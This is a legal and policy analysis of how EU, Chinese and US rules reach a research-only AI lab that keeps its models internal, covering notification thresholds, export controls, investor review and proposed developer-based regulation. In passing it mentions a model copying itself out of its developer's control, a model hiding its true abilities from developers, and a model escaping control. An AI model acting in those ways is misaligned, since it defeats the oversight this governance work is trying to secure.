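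## The EU AI Act: duties that begin when a model reaches the market

California's few duties for the example lab begin on the first day of its training run. The European Union's AI Act has stricter rules and a lower computing threshold (10^25 operations), but most of its duties for powerful models begin only when a company places a model on the European market. The Act doesn't settle whether a model used only by the company's own staff counts as placed on the market.

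### Models and systems

The Act treats AI models and AI systems separately. A model is what training produces. A system is a model plus whatever lets it do something, such as an interface, software tools and access to servers. Article 2 applies the Act to companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market, or that place AI systems on the market or put them into service.

"Placing on the market" means making a model or system available in the EU for the first time, in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. "Putting into service" means supplying a system to a customer for first use, or "for own use in the Union for its intended purpose". A company's own use of a system can therefore bring it under the Act. But Article 2 doesn't mention putting a model into service, so on a literal reading the Act covers a model only once it reaches the market.

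This difference matters because the duties that would help most with a research-only lab concern models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists these duties. Any company that places a general-purpose model on the market must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed under the Act to present "systemic risk". The company must also test such a model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from attack.

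The strictest rules for systems concern "high-risk" uses such as hiring, education and medical devices. Writing code and running experiments are not among those uses. If the example lab's assistant counted as a system in service, little would change unless the duties for models also applied.

### The two research exemptions

Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that a company develops and uses for "the sole purpose of scientific research and development". The exemption has no time limit, so if a lab trained a small model only to study how deception arises, and never used it for anything else, the model would stay exempt for as long as it existed.

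Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model or system before the company places it on the market or puts it into service, even if the purpose is entirely commercial. This exemption covers the example lab's training run, but if internal use counts as putting a system into service, it ends for that system when staff start using it in their work. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so it might not protect a lab that tested an agent on other people's websites.

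One of the Act's recitals, which are introductory passages explaining the law's purpose, contrasts scientific research with "product-oriented" research, but the Act defines neither term. A lab with no product could argue that all its research is scientific. Safe Superintelligence would find this harder than most, because its slogan promises one product.

Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, looks for an answer in the EU's chemicals law, which makes a similar distinction. That law treats research as scientific if it takes place under controlled conditions and uses less than a tonne of a substance a year. Developing a product or scaling up its production is a separate category. Pistillo draws two tests from this, scale and purpose. Training a model with a deliberate fault to study that fault would pass both. Finding a way to use chips more efficiently would probably count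 as product-oriented, because it improves the training of future models.

Under these tests, the example lab's internal use isn't exempt, since its staff use a very large model to build better ones. But Pistillo recognises problems with both tests. Size is a poor guide, because the Large Hadron Collider is enormous and plainly scientific. Purpose is hard to establish, because a discovery about how models learn may end up in a product years later. Scientific research is a broader category under the EU's data protection law, where it includes technological development and privately funded work. A court that read the AI Act the same way might find the lab's internal use exempt.

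Companies and researchers have asked the Commission for more detail on how the exemptions work in practice, according to Interoperable Europe, an EU website on digital public services.

### The argument that internal use counts

Pistillo argues that the Act could cover much internal use, while accepting that the question is open. The most persuasive version of the argument relies on Recital 97 and has five steps:

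1. A lab trains a general-purpose model.
2. To make the model useful for research, the lab connects it to code, servers and software tools. The result is an AI system.
3. When staff in the EU start using the system, the lab puts it into service for its own use.
4. Under Recital 97, if a company builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market".
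5. The lab therefore has the same duties for the model as if it had released it.

The second step is realistic. A model without tools can't run experiments, so almost any lab that uses a model for serious research will have built a system around it.

Pistillo also considers a shorter argument, that a company's use of a model in its own business might already be "use on the Union market in the course of a commercial activity". But that reading removes most of the difference between placing something on the market and putting it into service, and Pistillo doubts that it fits the ordinary meaning of the words.

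Another argument is that it would be perverse for own use to trigger the Act only for systems without a general-purpose model, because a modest in-house tool could then fall under the Act while the lab's most capable system did not.

### The argument that it doesn't

The main objection to applying the Act on the basis of a company's own use of a model comes from the text. For general-purpose models, Article 2 mentions only placing them on the market. The Act's definition of such models also excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. If legislators had wanted a company's own use to be enough, they could have written it into the article, as they did for AI systems.

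A more specific difficulty is that the next sentence of Recital 97 removes the duties for models when a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others, as long as "the rights of natural persons are not affected". Pistillo quotes this exception in a footnote but doesn't explain how it fits the argument.

The exception suits a research-only lab better than any other kind of company. Anthropic and OpenAI use internal models to write code for the products they sell, so a regulator could reasonably call that work essential to providing those products. The example lab provides nothing to anyone, so its internal work can't be essential to a product unless future products count.

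A recital can't override the articles of a law, as Pistillo points out about a different recital. This weakens the exception and the five-step argument equally, because the argument's fourth step comes from the same recital as the exception.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give some support to each side. They repeat the rule about building a model into a system without mentioning the exception. But they count using a model for internal processes as an example of placing it on the market only if those processes are essential for providing a product or service to third parties, or affect people's rights in the EU. Pistillo cites this example as support but quotes only the words "used for internal processes". The omitted conditions make the example count against Pistillo's position for a lab with no customers.

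The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. Until it does, the exception probably protects a research-only lab, though Pistillo's argument is much stronger when applied to a company that already sells AI.

As a result, the duties for models would apply if the example lab used its model to screen job applicants, because screening affects people's rights. They probably would not apply if the lab used the same model only to design its successor, even though that use worries safety researchers far more.

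### When a lab must notify the Commission

Article 52 requires a company to notify the European Commission if training its model takes more than 10^25 operations. The notice is due without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets this threshold or the company learns that it will. The Commission expects companies to estimate the total before the main training run, since they have to reserve the chips in advance. The notice can therefore be due before training ends, or even before it starts.

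The example lab's run would use 20 times the threshold of 10^25 operations. On 60,000 chips, it would pass the threshold in less than five days. The lab would have to estimate the total to within 30 per cent, report it to two significant figures and explain its method. It could seek an exemption by proving that its model was exceptionally harmless, but its other duties would continue while the Commission decided. The Commission doesn't accept safeguards as grounds for an exemption because, in its view, a model with safeguards still poses systemic risks that the company must keep assessing and reducing.

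The EU also counts operations beyond the main training run. If a lab generates 100 private training examples and keeps the best ten, it must count the operations used to generate all 100. It can leave out safety tests and exploratory research that only informs its staff. Thinking Machines' Inkling, at roughly 1.1×10^25 operations, is close enough to the threshold that these rules could determine its status.

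A developer that has released nothing may still have this duty, depending on its plans. Article 52 applies to a "provider", which for a general-purpose model means a company that develops it and places it on the market. The Commission reads this to include companies training a model "with a view to placing the model on the market". A lab that intends to sell its model in Europe next year must therefore notify now. On the narrow reading, a lab that intends to keep its model to itself does not have to notify, however large the model is.

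A lab's intentions are hard to check and can change. A lab could truthfully tell officials that it had no plans to release a model, use it internally for two years, and then decide to sell it. It would presumably have to notify the Commission promptly then. The Commission regards later versions built from the same main training run as the same model, so the lab couldn't avoid its duties by claiming the released version was new. But officials would have known nothing during the two years when the lab was using the model to help build its successors.

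Safe Superintelligence plans to release a superintelligence eventually, but it could similarly argue that none of the models it trains before then is intended for the market.

### What the Code of Practice covers

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes in detail how companies can meet the Act's requirements. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show the Commission by other means that it complies. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) distinguishes the parts that apply throughout a model's life from the documents tied to its release.

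| Requirement in the Code | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Assess and reduce systemic risks | Throughout the model's life, including development |
| Report serious incidents | Throughout the model's life |
| Maintain a safety framework | Independently of any one release |
| Send a detailed report on the model | When the company places it on the market |
| Update that report | When the model's capabilities change materially |

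The Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with the main training run. It also counts serious cybersecurity breaches as incidents, including theft of the weights and a model copying itself out of the company's control. Unlike under SB 53, a theft counts even if nobody is hurt.

Officials would learn most about a research-only lab from the detailed report, which contains test results and must describe how the company uses the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. The Code also lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. But Kwon and Casper conclude that, because the report is due only when a model reaches the market, for an internal model officials would mainly see a general safety framework and reports of any serious incidents.

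Even under the requirements that apply throughout a model's life, the company sets its own risk levels and decides whether a change is important enough for a new assessment. An internal model may gain new tools and extra training every week, and the company could treat each change as minor even if together they made the system much more capable.

All this applies only to models the Act already covers. If the Act doesn't cover the example lab's model, the Code's references to the entire life of a model don't change that.

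### The example lab in Paris and in California

Suppose first that the example lab and its 80 staff are in Paris. On Pistillo's reading, the lab placed its model on the market when staff began using it with the lab's tools and servers. So it would have to notify the Commission, test the model for systemic risks, secure the weights and report serious incidents. The narrow reading treats internal use as placing a model on the market only in the cases the Commission lists. On that reading, the lab would have none of these duties until it planned a release.

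If the lab is in California and has no staff or users in Europe, the Act does not apply to it under either reading, regardless of its size or computing power.

| Situation | Duties on Pistillo's reading | Duties on the narrow reading |
|---|---|---|
| Paris, research use only | Yes | No |
| Paris, model also screens job applicants | Yes | Yes |
| California, nobody in Europe uses it | No | No |
| California, one researcher works from Paris | Probably | No |
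| Either place, sold to European customers | Yes | Yes |

The researcher in Paris matters because the Act also covers people and companies in the EU who use an AI system, and foreign companies whose systems produce output used in the EU. Pistillo gives the example of a foreign lab whose internal system produces research that its European staff use. It is unclear how courts will interpret "in the Union", but the lab could avoid the question by blocking access from Europe.

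This makes the broad reading easier to avoid. A founder could stay outside the Act by basing the lab in San Francisco rather than Paris, at least until the lab wanted European customers. AMI Labs, which has its headquarters in Paris, faces this choice, although its world models may not count as general-purpose models.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Its AI Office can now demand information, evaluate models itself, and require a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the market. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

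The fixed amount matters for a lab without revenue, because a fine of 3 per cent of its revenue would be zero. A €15 million fine would be about 1.5 per cent of the example lab's yearly research budget. This is a modest deterrent, but the example lab faces no civil penalty under SB 53.

These powers apply to providers, so they have the same gap as the notification duty. Officials can demand documents from a company that has placed a model on the market, but they may not know that an unreleased model exists, as Kwon and Casper point out.

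In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It changed several parts of Article 2 but left the market trigger and both research exemptions as they were. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the wording on who counts as a covered provider is also unchanged. The amendment therefore did not settle the question of internal use.

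Three of the changes could still affect a research-only lab:

- The AI Office became the main supervisor of systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group. It would therefore be responsible for both the Paris lab's model and the assistant built on it, and the amended Act provides for on-site inspections.
- The rules for high-risk systems will apply later than planned. For uses such as hiring, the date moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and for systems in regulated products it moved from August 2027 to August 2028. Until December 2027, a lab that screened applicants with its model would not have to follow the special rules for hiring systems.
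- The Commission lost the power to approve the Code of Practice by a formal act, which would have given the Code general validity across the EU.

The Act places few duties on a research assistant as a system. The inspection power could let inspectors see an internal model at work in the building, but they might find little to enforce unless the duties for models also applied.

### China's exemption for research

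China's interim measures on generative AI services, in force since August 2023, exempt research more clearly than the EU does. They apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. Companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public are exempt. These organizations don't have to show that their research is scientific, and they can use the technology commercially in-house without losing the exemption. The example lab would have no duties under these measures if it were in Shanghai, and neither does Lin Junyang's new company as long as it offers nothing to the public.

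Other Chinese rules do apply to research. Since December 2023, companies have needed an ethics review for some sensitive projects, and certain highly autonomous decision systems need a second review by outside experts. In August 2025, China's industry ministry published draft rules on ethics reviews specifically for AI research and development. The reviews apply even if a company releases nothing, but its own ethics committee can usually do the first review.

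A model AI law by scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences would go further. First published in August 2023, it would create a "negative list" of risky AI products and services, and a company would need a government permit to develop or sell anything on the list. The model law is an academic proposal, not a government bill, but under a law like it, officials could refuse permission before a lab had anything to release.

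## US federal powers over a lab that sells nothing

For about a year, the US government required American companies to report their largest training runs, whether or not they planned to release anything. President Biden created this requirement in Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023, and President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. No federal measure since has imposed a comparable requirement on research-only labs.

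### The 2023 reporting rule

The order appears in the Federal Register (2023). It applied to companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models", or had shown an intent to. These are broadly capable models that could also pose a serious risk to security or public health. Until the Commerce Department settled on a more detailed definition, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold California later adopted. For models trained mainly on biological data, the threshold was 10^23. A company had to tell the government about:

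- any training it was doing or planning, and how it protected that training from sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how the company guarded them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm, and what the company had done to make the model safer

Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report the clusters' location and computing power. The threshold for clusters was 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100 chips at the peak speed assumed for the example lab. A cluster of 60,000 chips would have been below this, but the example lab would still have had to report because its training run was twice the threshold for models.

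Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets a president demand information to judge whether American industry can meet the country's defence needs. The Commerce Department argued in the Federal Register (2024) that defence manufacturers would want to build these models into their products, so the government needed to know who was developing them, whether they were reliable and whether an enemy could sabotage them. This is a reasonable argument, but it made safety reporting depend on a law about military supplies, and some Republicans objected that Biden had stretched the law too far.

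Commerce sent out a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, but only to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. A lab that officials had never heard of wouldn't have received one. The permanent rule that Commerce proposed that September would have required companies to come forward themselves, by emailing Commerce each quarter if they planned a training run of more than 10^26 operations in the next six months. Commerce would then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. The rule defined "company" to include non-profits and research centres, so a lab set up as a charity, as OpenAI once was, would have had the same duty.

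If this rule had been in force and the example lab had planned to start training on 1 September, the timetable would have looked like this:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 15 April | The lab reports the planned run, because this notice covers plans up to 15 October |
| Within 30 days of receiving Commerce's questions | The lab describes its security, who holds its weights and any test results |
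| 1 September | Training starts |
| Early December | Training ends, if the lab uses 60,000 chips |
| The next seven quarters | The lab confirms each time that it has no new run or cluster to report |

Officials would have known about the run more than four months before it began, whereas under SB 53 California might not learn of it until something went wrong.

The work would have been manageable. Commerce estimated that it would take companies 5,000 hours a year in total, and thought that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds. If 15 companies shared the hours equally, each would spend about 333 hours a year, or roughly two months of one person's time. The answers would also have been confidential, which would have eased worries about competitors.

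The rule would not have let officials stop a training run. It also would have required companies to report test results but not to run tests, so a lab that had run none could truthfully have said so. That answer would still have helped officials decide which labs to worry about.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that Commerce had not finalized the rule when Trump revoked the underlying order on 20 January 2025. Safe Superintelligence was then seven months old, and Thinking Machines launched publicly a month later. Most of the money in Etzioni's table came after the duty ended.

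### The voluntary framework of 2026

Trump's order on advanced models came on 2 June 2026, after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. It deals with cybersecurity rather than AI safety in general. Under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their cyber abilities. A developer can then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The order states that it doesn't authorise any mandatory licence.

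The 30 days count back from a planned release, so the period never starts for a lab that plans no release. A provision that would suit the example lab better lets a developer ask officials whether a model still "under development" counts as covered. The lab could get a government opinion on its model's hacking ability this way, but it doesn't have to ask. Even if it did, a model that was mediocre at hacking but excellent at AI research wouldn't count as covered. The Congressional Research Service warns of similar gaps if major developers decline to take part or officials define the covered models too narrowly.

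The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and chose not to publish it, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article by Adam Conner for the left-leaning Center for American Progress. Conner's October article in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI...* (2026), points out that outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covered or who had access to the document. A new lab might therefore be unable to find out whether the government hoped to hear from it.

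### How the government made Anthropic withdraw two models

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic would need a licence to export either model or give any foreign person access, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The department threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" in the letter, the Miami Herald reported. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. The company couldn't sort its customers by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

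Another company, reportedly Amazon, had shown officials a way around Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, compared the result to a working cyber weapon, while Anthropic said it had exposed only a few minor flaws that the government already knew about. On 26 June the Commerce Department exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the controls on Mythos, and on 30 June it withdrew the controls on both models. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to.

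Conner argues that this episode turned the voluntary framework into a licensing system in practice. OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6, but two weeks after the letter it limited the launch to a small group of partners at the government's request. The wider release came only after the administration approved it in July. OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose its two best products, which gave it a strong reason to agree to the request.

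This is convincing for companies with customers, but the threat would be weaker against a research-only lab, which has no product to withdraw or launch to delay. It would mainly affect Safe Superintelligence when the lab wanted to release something.

### Export controls on a model that stays inside the company

Export controls could still apply to an unreleased model. The legal case for controlling access by a lab's own staff is stronger than the case for controlling access by Anthropic's customers.

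Under the export rules, giving a foreign national controlled technology inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Lawyers call this a "deemed export", and it requires a "release" of the technology itself. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that a chatbot conversation qualifies, since the customer never sees the model's weights, design or source code. Commerce had previously treated remote use of software as a service that the rules didn't cover. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought Commerce lacked the power to regulate it.

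By contrast, an employee's direct access to the weights is probably a release, according to the Harvard essay, which cites *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* by the law professor Rozenshtein (2026). Rozenshtein calls the weights "the cleanest fit" for export controls. He points out that a control on weights would hardly affect Anthropic's customers, because the weights never leave the company's servers, but it would affect employees who are neither citizens nor permanent residents.

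If 20 of the example lab's 80 staff are in this group, a letter like Anthropic's could bar them from the weights the day it arrived, but the other 60 could keep using the model to design its successor. Rozenshtein warns that such a ban might exclude some of the researchers a company needs to fix the problem that worried the government. Safe Superintelligence would also need a licence to send controlled weights to its office in Tel Aviv.

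A lab rarely needs permission, though, because model weights aren't on Commerce's list of controlled technologies. A Biden rule from January 2025 would have added the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but in May 2025 Commerce announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could use a temporary category for new technologies and publish the technical limits that concern it. If Commerce chose 10^26 operations again, the example lab would need licences for many of its foreign staff. Officials would learn from the applications that the model existed, roughly what it was, and who would work on it.

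Export controls govern who receives a technology, so officials wouldn't learn from them whether a model had deceived its developers. The controls also don't address an American employee who misuses a model, or a model that acts on its own. They generally exempt published software, so a lab might escape them by putting its weights online. That exemption may suit a law about foreign access to secrets, but it would make little sense in a safety law, because it would reward a lab for giving a dangerous model to everyone.

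Commerce also needs a reason to send a letter. It heard about the weakness in Fable's safeguards because another company could experiment with the model. Nobody outside the example lab could discover a similar weakness in its models.

### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), a Senate bill, would give federal testers much more access to unreleased models. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced it on 29 September 2025, the day Newsom signed SB 53. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy for systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of the developer's revenue.

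The bill covers anyone who designs, produces, owns or substantially modifies such a system for commerce between states or with other countries. A developer qualifies as soon as it is "taking steps to initiate a training run", so the example lab would probably be covered before its model existed. The lab might argue that a model for its own staff isn't for use in commerce, but the reference to training runs makes this argument difficult, especially if the lab rented computers in another state.

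A covered developer would have to take part in the programme and, if the department asked, hand over the model's code, training data and weights. The department would look for weapons risks, loss of control and "scheming behavior", which includes a model hiding its true abilities from its developers. The department would give the developer a formal report on the risks and recommend ways to contain them.

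The bill's main sanction would bar a developer that hadn't met these duties from deploying its system. The bill defines deployment as providing access "outside the custody of the developer", so a lab that never planned to deploy could ignore the ban.

A developer that refused to take part, or to hand over what the department asked for, would be fined at least $1 million a day, even if it released nothing. The example lab spends about $3 million a day on research, so the minimum fine would raise its costs by a third. If it kept refusing, its $3 billion would last about two years instead of two years and nine months.

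The main difficulty is that the Department of Energy would have to know which labs to contact. The bill doesn't require labs to register or report training runs, and it doesn't specify how a lab should "participate" if nobody has contacted it. A secretive lab could be breaking the law from the first day of training without officials noticing. Commerce's 2024 proposal would have required companies to identify themselves but, unlike the bill, would not have let officials run tests. The two would work well together because the department could learn from the quarterly notices which labs to contact.

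Testing would also create a security risk. If the department held copies of many companies' weights, a single theft could expose them all. Officials could reduce this risk by testing models on the companies' own servers.

The bill would not let the department stop a training run or internal use, however bad the test results were. Officials would use the results to recommend permanent rules to Congress within 360 days. They would also have to develop options for controlling superintelligence, including nationalisation. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

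Hawley and Blumenthal's bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day they introduced it. The policy tracker Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* lists it as under deliberation and records no step after its introduction. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both houses pass it first. Rozenshtein and Dario Amodei also want Congress to set clear standards for restricting frontier models, and Amodei has proposed his own legislation.

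### Foreign investors

The government can also learn about a lab through its foreign investors. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of agencies led by the Treasury, reviews deals that could give a foreign buyer control of an American company. Since 2018 it has also been able to review smaller stakes in companies with sensitive technology, infrastructure or personal data, if the stake gives the investor more than a financial return, such as a board seat or access to technical secrets. If the committee finds a threat to national security, it can demand changes to the deal, and the president can block or reverse it.

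The committee has acted against a start-up's investor before the start-up had a product on the market. In November 2023, Bloomberg reported that the committee had made a Saudi Aramco venture fund sell its shares in Rain, an AI chip designer that Sam Altman had backed early on.

The committee may find it harder to review foreign investment in a language-model lab than in a chip designer, because the technology it treats as sensitive is mostly technology under export controls. Model weights are not on the control list, so a foreign fund could perhaps buy 5 per cent of the example lab and send an observer to its board meetings without falling under the committee's authority. A new control on weights would probably change that, since technology that Commerce controls under its emerging-technology power counts as sensitive. Commerce cited this power in its letter to Anthropic.

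Even when the committee has authority over a deal, most companies can choose whether to notify it. Filing is compulsory mainly when the foreign investor would need an export licence for the company's technology, or when an investor largely owned by a foreign government buys at least a quarter of a sensitive business. Albania's government reportedly invested $10 million in Thinking Machines in 2025, which would be less than 0.1 per cent of the company at a $12 billion valuation. The committee can look for unreported deals, but it can question companies only about those it learns of.

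In a full review of the example lab, officials would ask who owned the lab, what it was building, who could see its research and how it protected its weights. They could then require the lab to keep the weights away from the investor or appoint a security officer. The law keeps these filings confidential, so the public would learn little.

The committee can act only on risks that come from the foreign investment, so it isn't a safety regulator. If the example lab's model schemed, the committee would have no grounds to order tests, because the model would be just as dangerous if all the lab's shareholders were American. In February 2025, Trump said that the government would stop using complex, open-ended agreements in these cases, which makes long-term supervision of a lab less likely. A lab can also avoid the committee altogether by raising its money only from Americans, which many of these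 labs could easily do.

### What a lab must tell investors and the SEC

A lab that sells no products must still follow securities law if it sells shares to American investors. Companies that sell shares to the public must publish a detailed prospectus, as Anthropic did. Private sales to wealthy people and investment funds are exempt, but a company that uses the most common exemption must file a short notice called Form D with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The notice is due 15 days after the first sale, and anyone can read it online.

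| Item on Form D | The example lab's answer |
|---|---|
| Executives and directors | Their names and addresses |
| Industry | "Other Technology" |
| Revenue | "No Revenues" or "Decline to Disclose" |
| Amount sold | $3 billion, if it was all one offering |
| Number of investors | The total, without their names |
| Models, computing power and safety tests | The form doesn't ask |

The list of directors could be the most useful item on a secretive lab's Form D. A filing from Safe Superintelligence would name the directors the company has never announced. But a company can legally skip the form by relying on a broader exemption in the statute, and some start-ups do this to avoid publicizing a funding round.

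An official could still use Form D to find labs worth asking about. A search for young technology companies that had raised more than $500 million and reported no revenue would take an afternoon. The results would include companies that have nothing to do with AI and would miss labs that had not filed the form.

The ban on fraud applies to private companies as well as public ones. A company selling shares may not lie about anything important to investors, or leave out a fact if doing so makes its other statements misleading. In 2018 the SEC charged Theranos, a private blood-testing company, and its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, with raising more than $700 million by exaggerating what their technology could do.

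If the example lab falsely told investors that outside experts had tested its model, the SEC could bring a similar case. It could demand internal emails and test results, and question staff under oath. These investigative powers are stronger than those California's emergency office has under SB 53. But the SEC would need to suspect fraud first, and it often learns about fraud at private companies from employees, journalists or investors who have lost money.

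A company also usually has no duty under securities law to disclose a danger, unless its silence makes something else it has said misleading. General optimism is rarely fraud either. A lab that honestly told its investors, "Our model might escape our control, and we intend to keep training it", would have complied with the law. Securities law protects people who buy shares, and everyone else benefits only when their interests coincide with those of the shareholders.

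Securities law may be most useful for protecting staff. The SEC forbids companies, including private ones, from using confidentiality agreements to stop people reporting possible violations to it. In July 2024 whistleblowers from OpenAI complained to the SEC that the company's agreements had done this. Whistleblowers can receive 10 to 30 per cent of the money the SEC collects if the penalties exceed $1 million, and they can sue an employer that punishes them for reporting to the SEC.

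At the example lab, this protection could cover the 77 employees whose jobs don't involve safety and who may fall outside SB 53's whistleblower rules. A researcher could give the SEC evidence that managers had shown investors false test results, but would have nothing to report to the agency if the model was dangerous and investors had been told so.

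## Proposals to regulate the developer instead of the product

Several proposals would extend AI safety law by basing duties on facts about the developer, such as its research spending or how its staff use a model. Those duties could apply long before a release, or without one. Securities law similarly applies to a lab with nothing on sale, because it governs the company's dealings with investors.

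### Why existing rules miss internal models

Kwon and Casper found the same three gaps in the EU's AI Act, the California and New York laws, and Hawley and Blumenthal's bill.

California and New York require large developers to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines "extensively". The term could refer to the number of hours or staff, or to how heavily the company relies on the results.

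Another problem with regulating the product is that laws rely on checks at particular moments, while an internal model can change every day, often in steps that managers judge too small to report. Staff can also adapt one assessed model for several jobs, and each version then changes separately.

The last gap arises because officials normally establish that a law covers a company before they demand documents and judge whether it has complied. To establish that the law covers a lab, they may need to know how much computing power it used or what its model can do, but they can't demand that information until they have established coverage. When a company releases a model, users, journalists and competitors help officials get this information.

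The circular problem matters most for the example lab, because even a clear law would do little if no official knew the lab had a model. Unclear scope comes next, because the lab's lawyers would settle doubtful points in its favour and nobody outside would know enough to disagree. Outdated checks matter least for now, since hardly any law requires the lab to check its model. They would become a serious problem once a law did, because a lab without customers has no reason to keep any version of its model stable.

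### Research spending as a trigger

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2025) proposes regulating the company as a whole. Its sample statute covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. SB 53's revenue test uses only the previous year's revenue, so a test that includes planned spending could apply much earlier.

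Proponents of regulating the developer argue that some of the worst risks don't come from the properties of any particular model. A spy could steal a training method, an employee could sabotage the monitoring system, or managers could quietly abolish an internal safety committee. A law about models would miss these risks. Proponents also expect the list of leading companies to change more slowly than the technology, so legislators would have to revise a law about developers less often.

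Regulating the developer would also simplify disclosure, because nobody would have to decide whether recent changes had produced a "new" model. The developer could report at regular intervals any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it had found in the models it was training, storing or using.

The example lab spends $1.1 billion a year on research, so it would only just be covered. If it could classify $100 million of that as something other than advanced AI research, it would not be covered. Four of the labs in Etzioni's table had raised less than $1 billion in total by May 2026, so they couldn't have reached the threshold even by spending everything in one year. One of them, Recursive Superintelligence, is trying to automate AI research. Ineffable would have had to spend almost all its money in a year to reach the threshold, and it might still have argued that its superlearner fell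 outside the sample statute, which refers to training on "extensive, diverse datasets".

Ball and Ramakrishnan chose the $1 billion spending threshold as an illustration, and legislators could lower it. They accept that dangerous abilities might spread to companies well behind the frontier, and admit they have no very good answer if this happens. They are more confident about dealing with companies that split their spending among subsidiaries to stay below the threshold. Courts already treat closely connected companies as one in bankruptcy, labour and banking cases, and so few companies work at the frontier that such a split would be obvious.

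On 7 July 2025, the day the Carnegie paper appeared, Anthropic proposed a transparency law with a similar trigger. It would apply to companies with annual revenue of about $100 million or annual research or capital spending of about $1 billion, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models*. These companies would have to publish a safety framework and system cards, and protect whistleblowers. The spending test would have covered the example lab, but SB 53, which Newsom signed twelve weeks later, included only a revenue test.

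Anthropic (2026) kept the spending test in its Advanced AI Framework, published in June. The framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The example lab would be covered because of its spending. Anthropic suggests that legislators might later add a test based on capabilities, because dangerous models may become cheaper to train.

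### Registration before training

A spending test alone doesn't solve the circular problem. Private American labs don't publish their accounts, so officials would still need a lab to identify itself.

New York requires large frontier developers to register before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and to renew every two years. The example lab is exempt because it has no revenue. Kwon and Casper point out that officials would learn from a registration who the developer was, but not which internal systems it had or what those systems could do.

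The Commerce Department's abandoned 2024 rule would have worked better for regulating a research-only lab, because it would have required companies to give notice of planned training runs. A lab could have broken the rule by not giving notice, so officials would also have needed another source of information. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) suggests reports on how customers use data centres, along with risk assessments and approvals before training. If a cloud company reported that one customer had rented 60,000 chips for three months, officials could check whether that customer had registered.

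### Duties that depend on what a model does

Kwon and Casper suggest that duties could begin when a model does work the company relies on, has access to sensitive infrastructure, or runs with reduced safeguards. A lab couldn't avoid these duties by calling its work research. If the example lab's model wrote code on the lab's servers and ran the experiments used to develop its successor, it would probably meet the first two tests, regardless of how much the lab had spent on training.

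These tests fit the danger well, but officials would depend on the lab to describe its own work honestly. Kwon and Casper's alternative, counting the operations a company uses to run a model after training, is easier to verify but a cruder measure of risk. If the limit were 10^24 operations, a lab running its model on 1,000 chips at the usual speed would reach it in about 29 days. The lab's duties would begin only then, even if the model were dangerous from the start.

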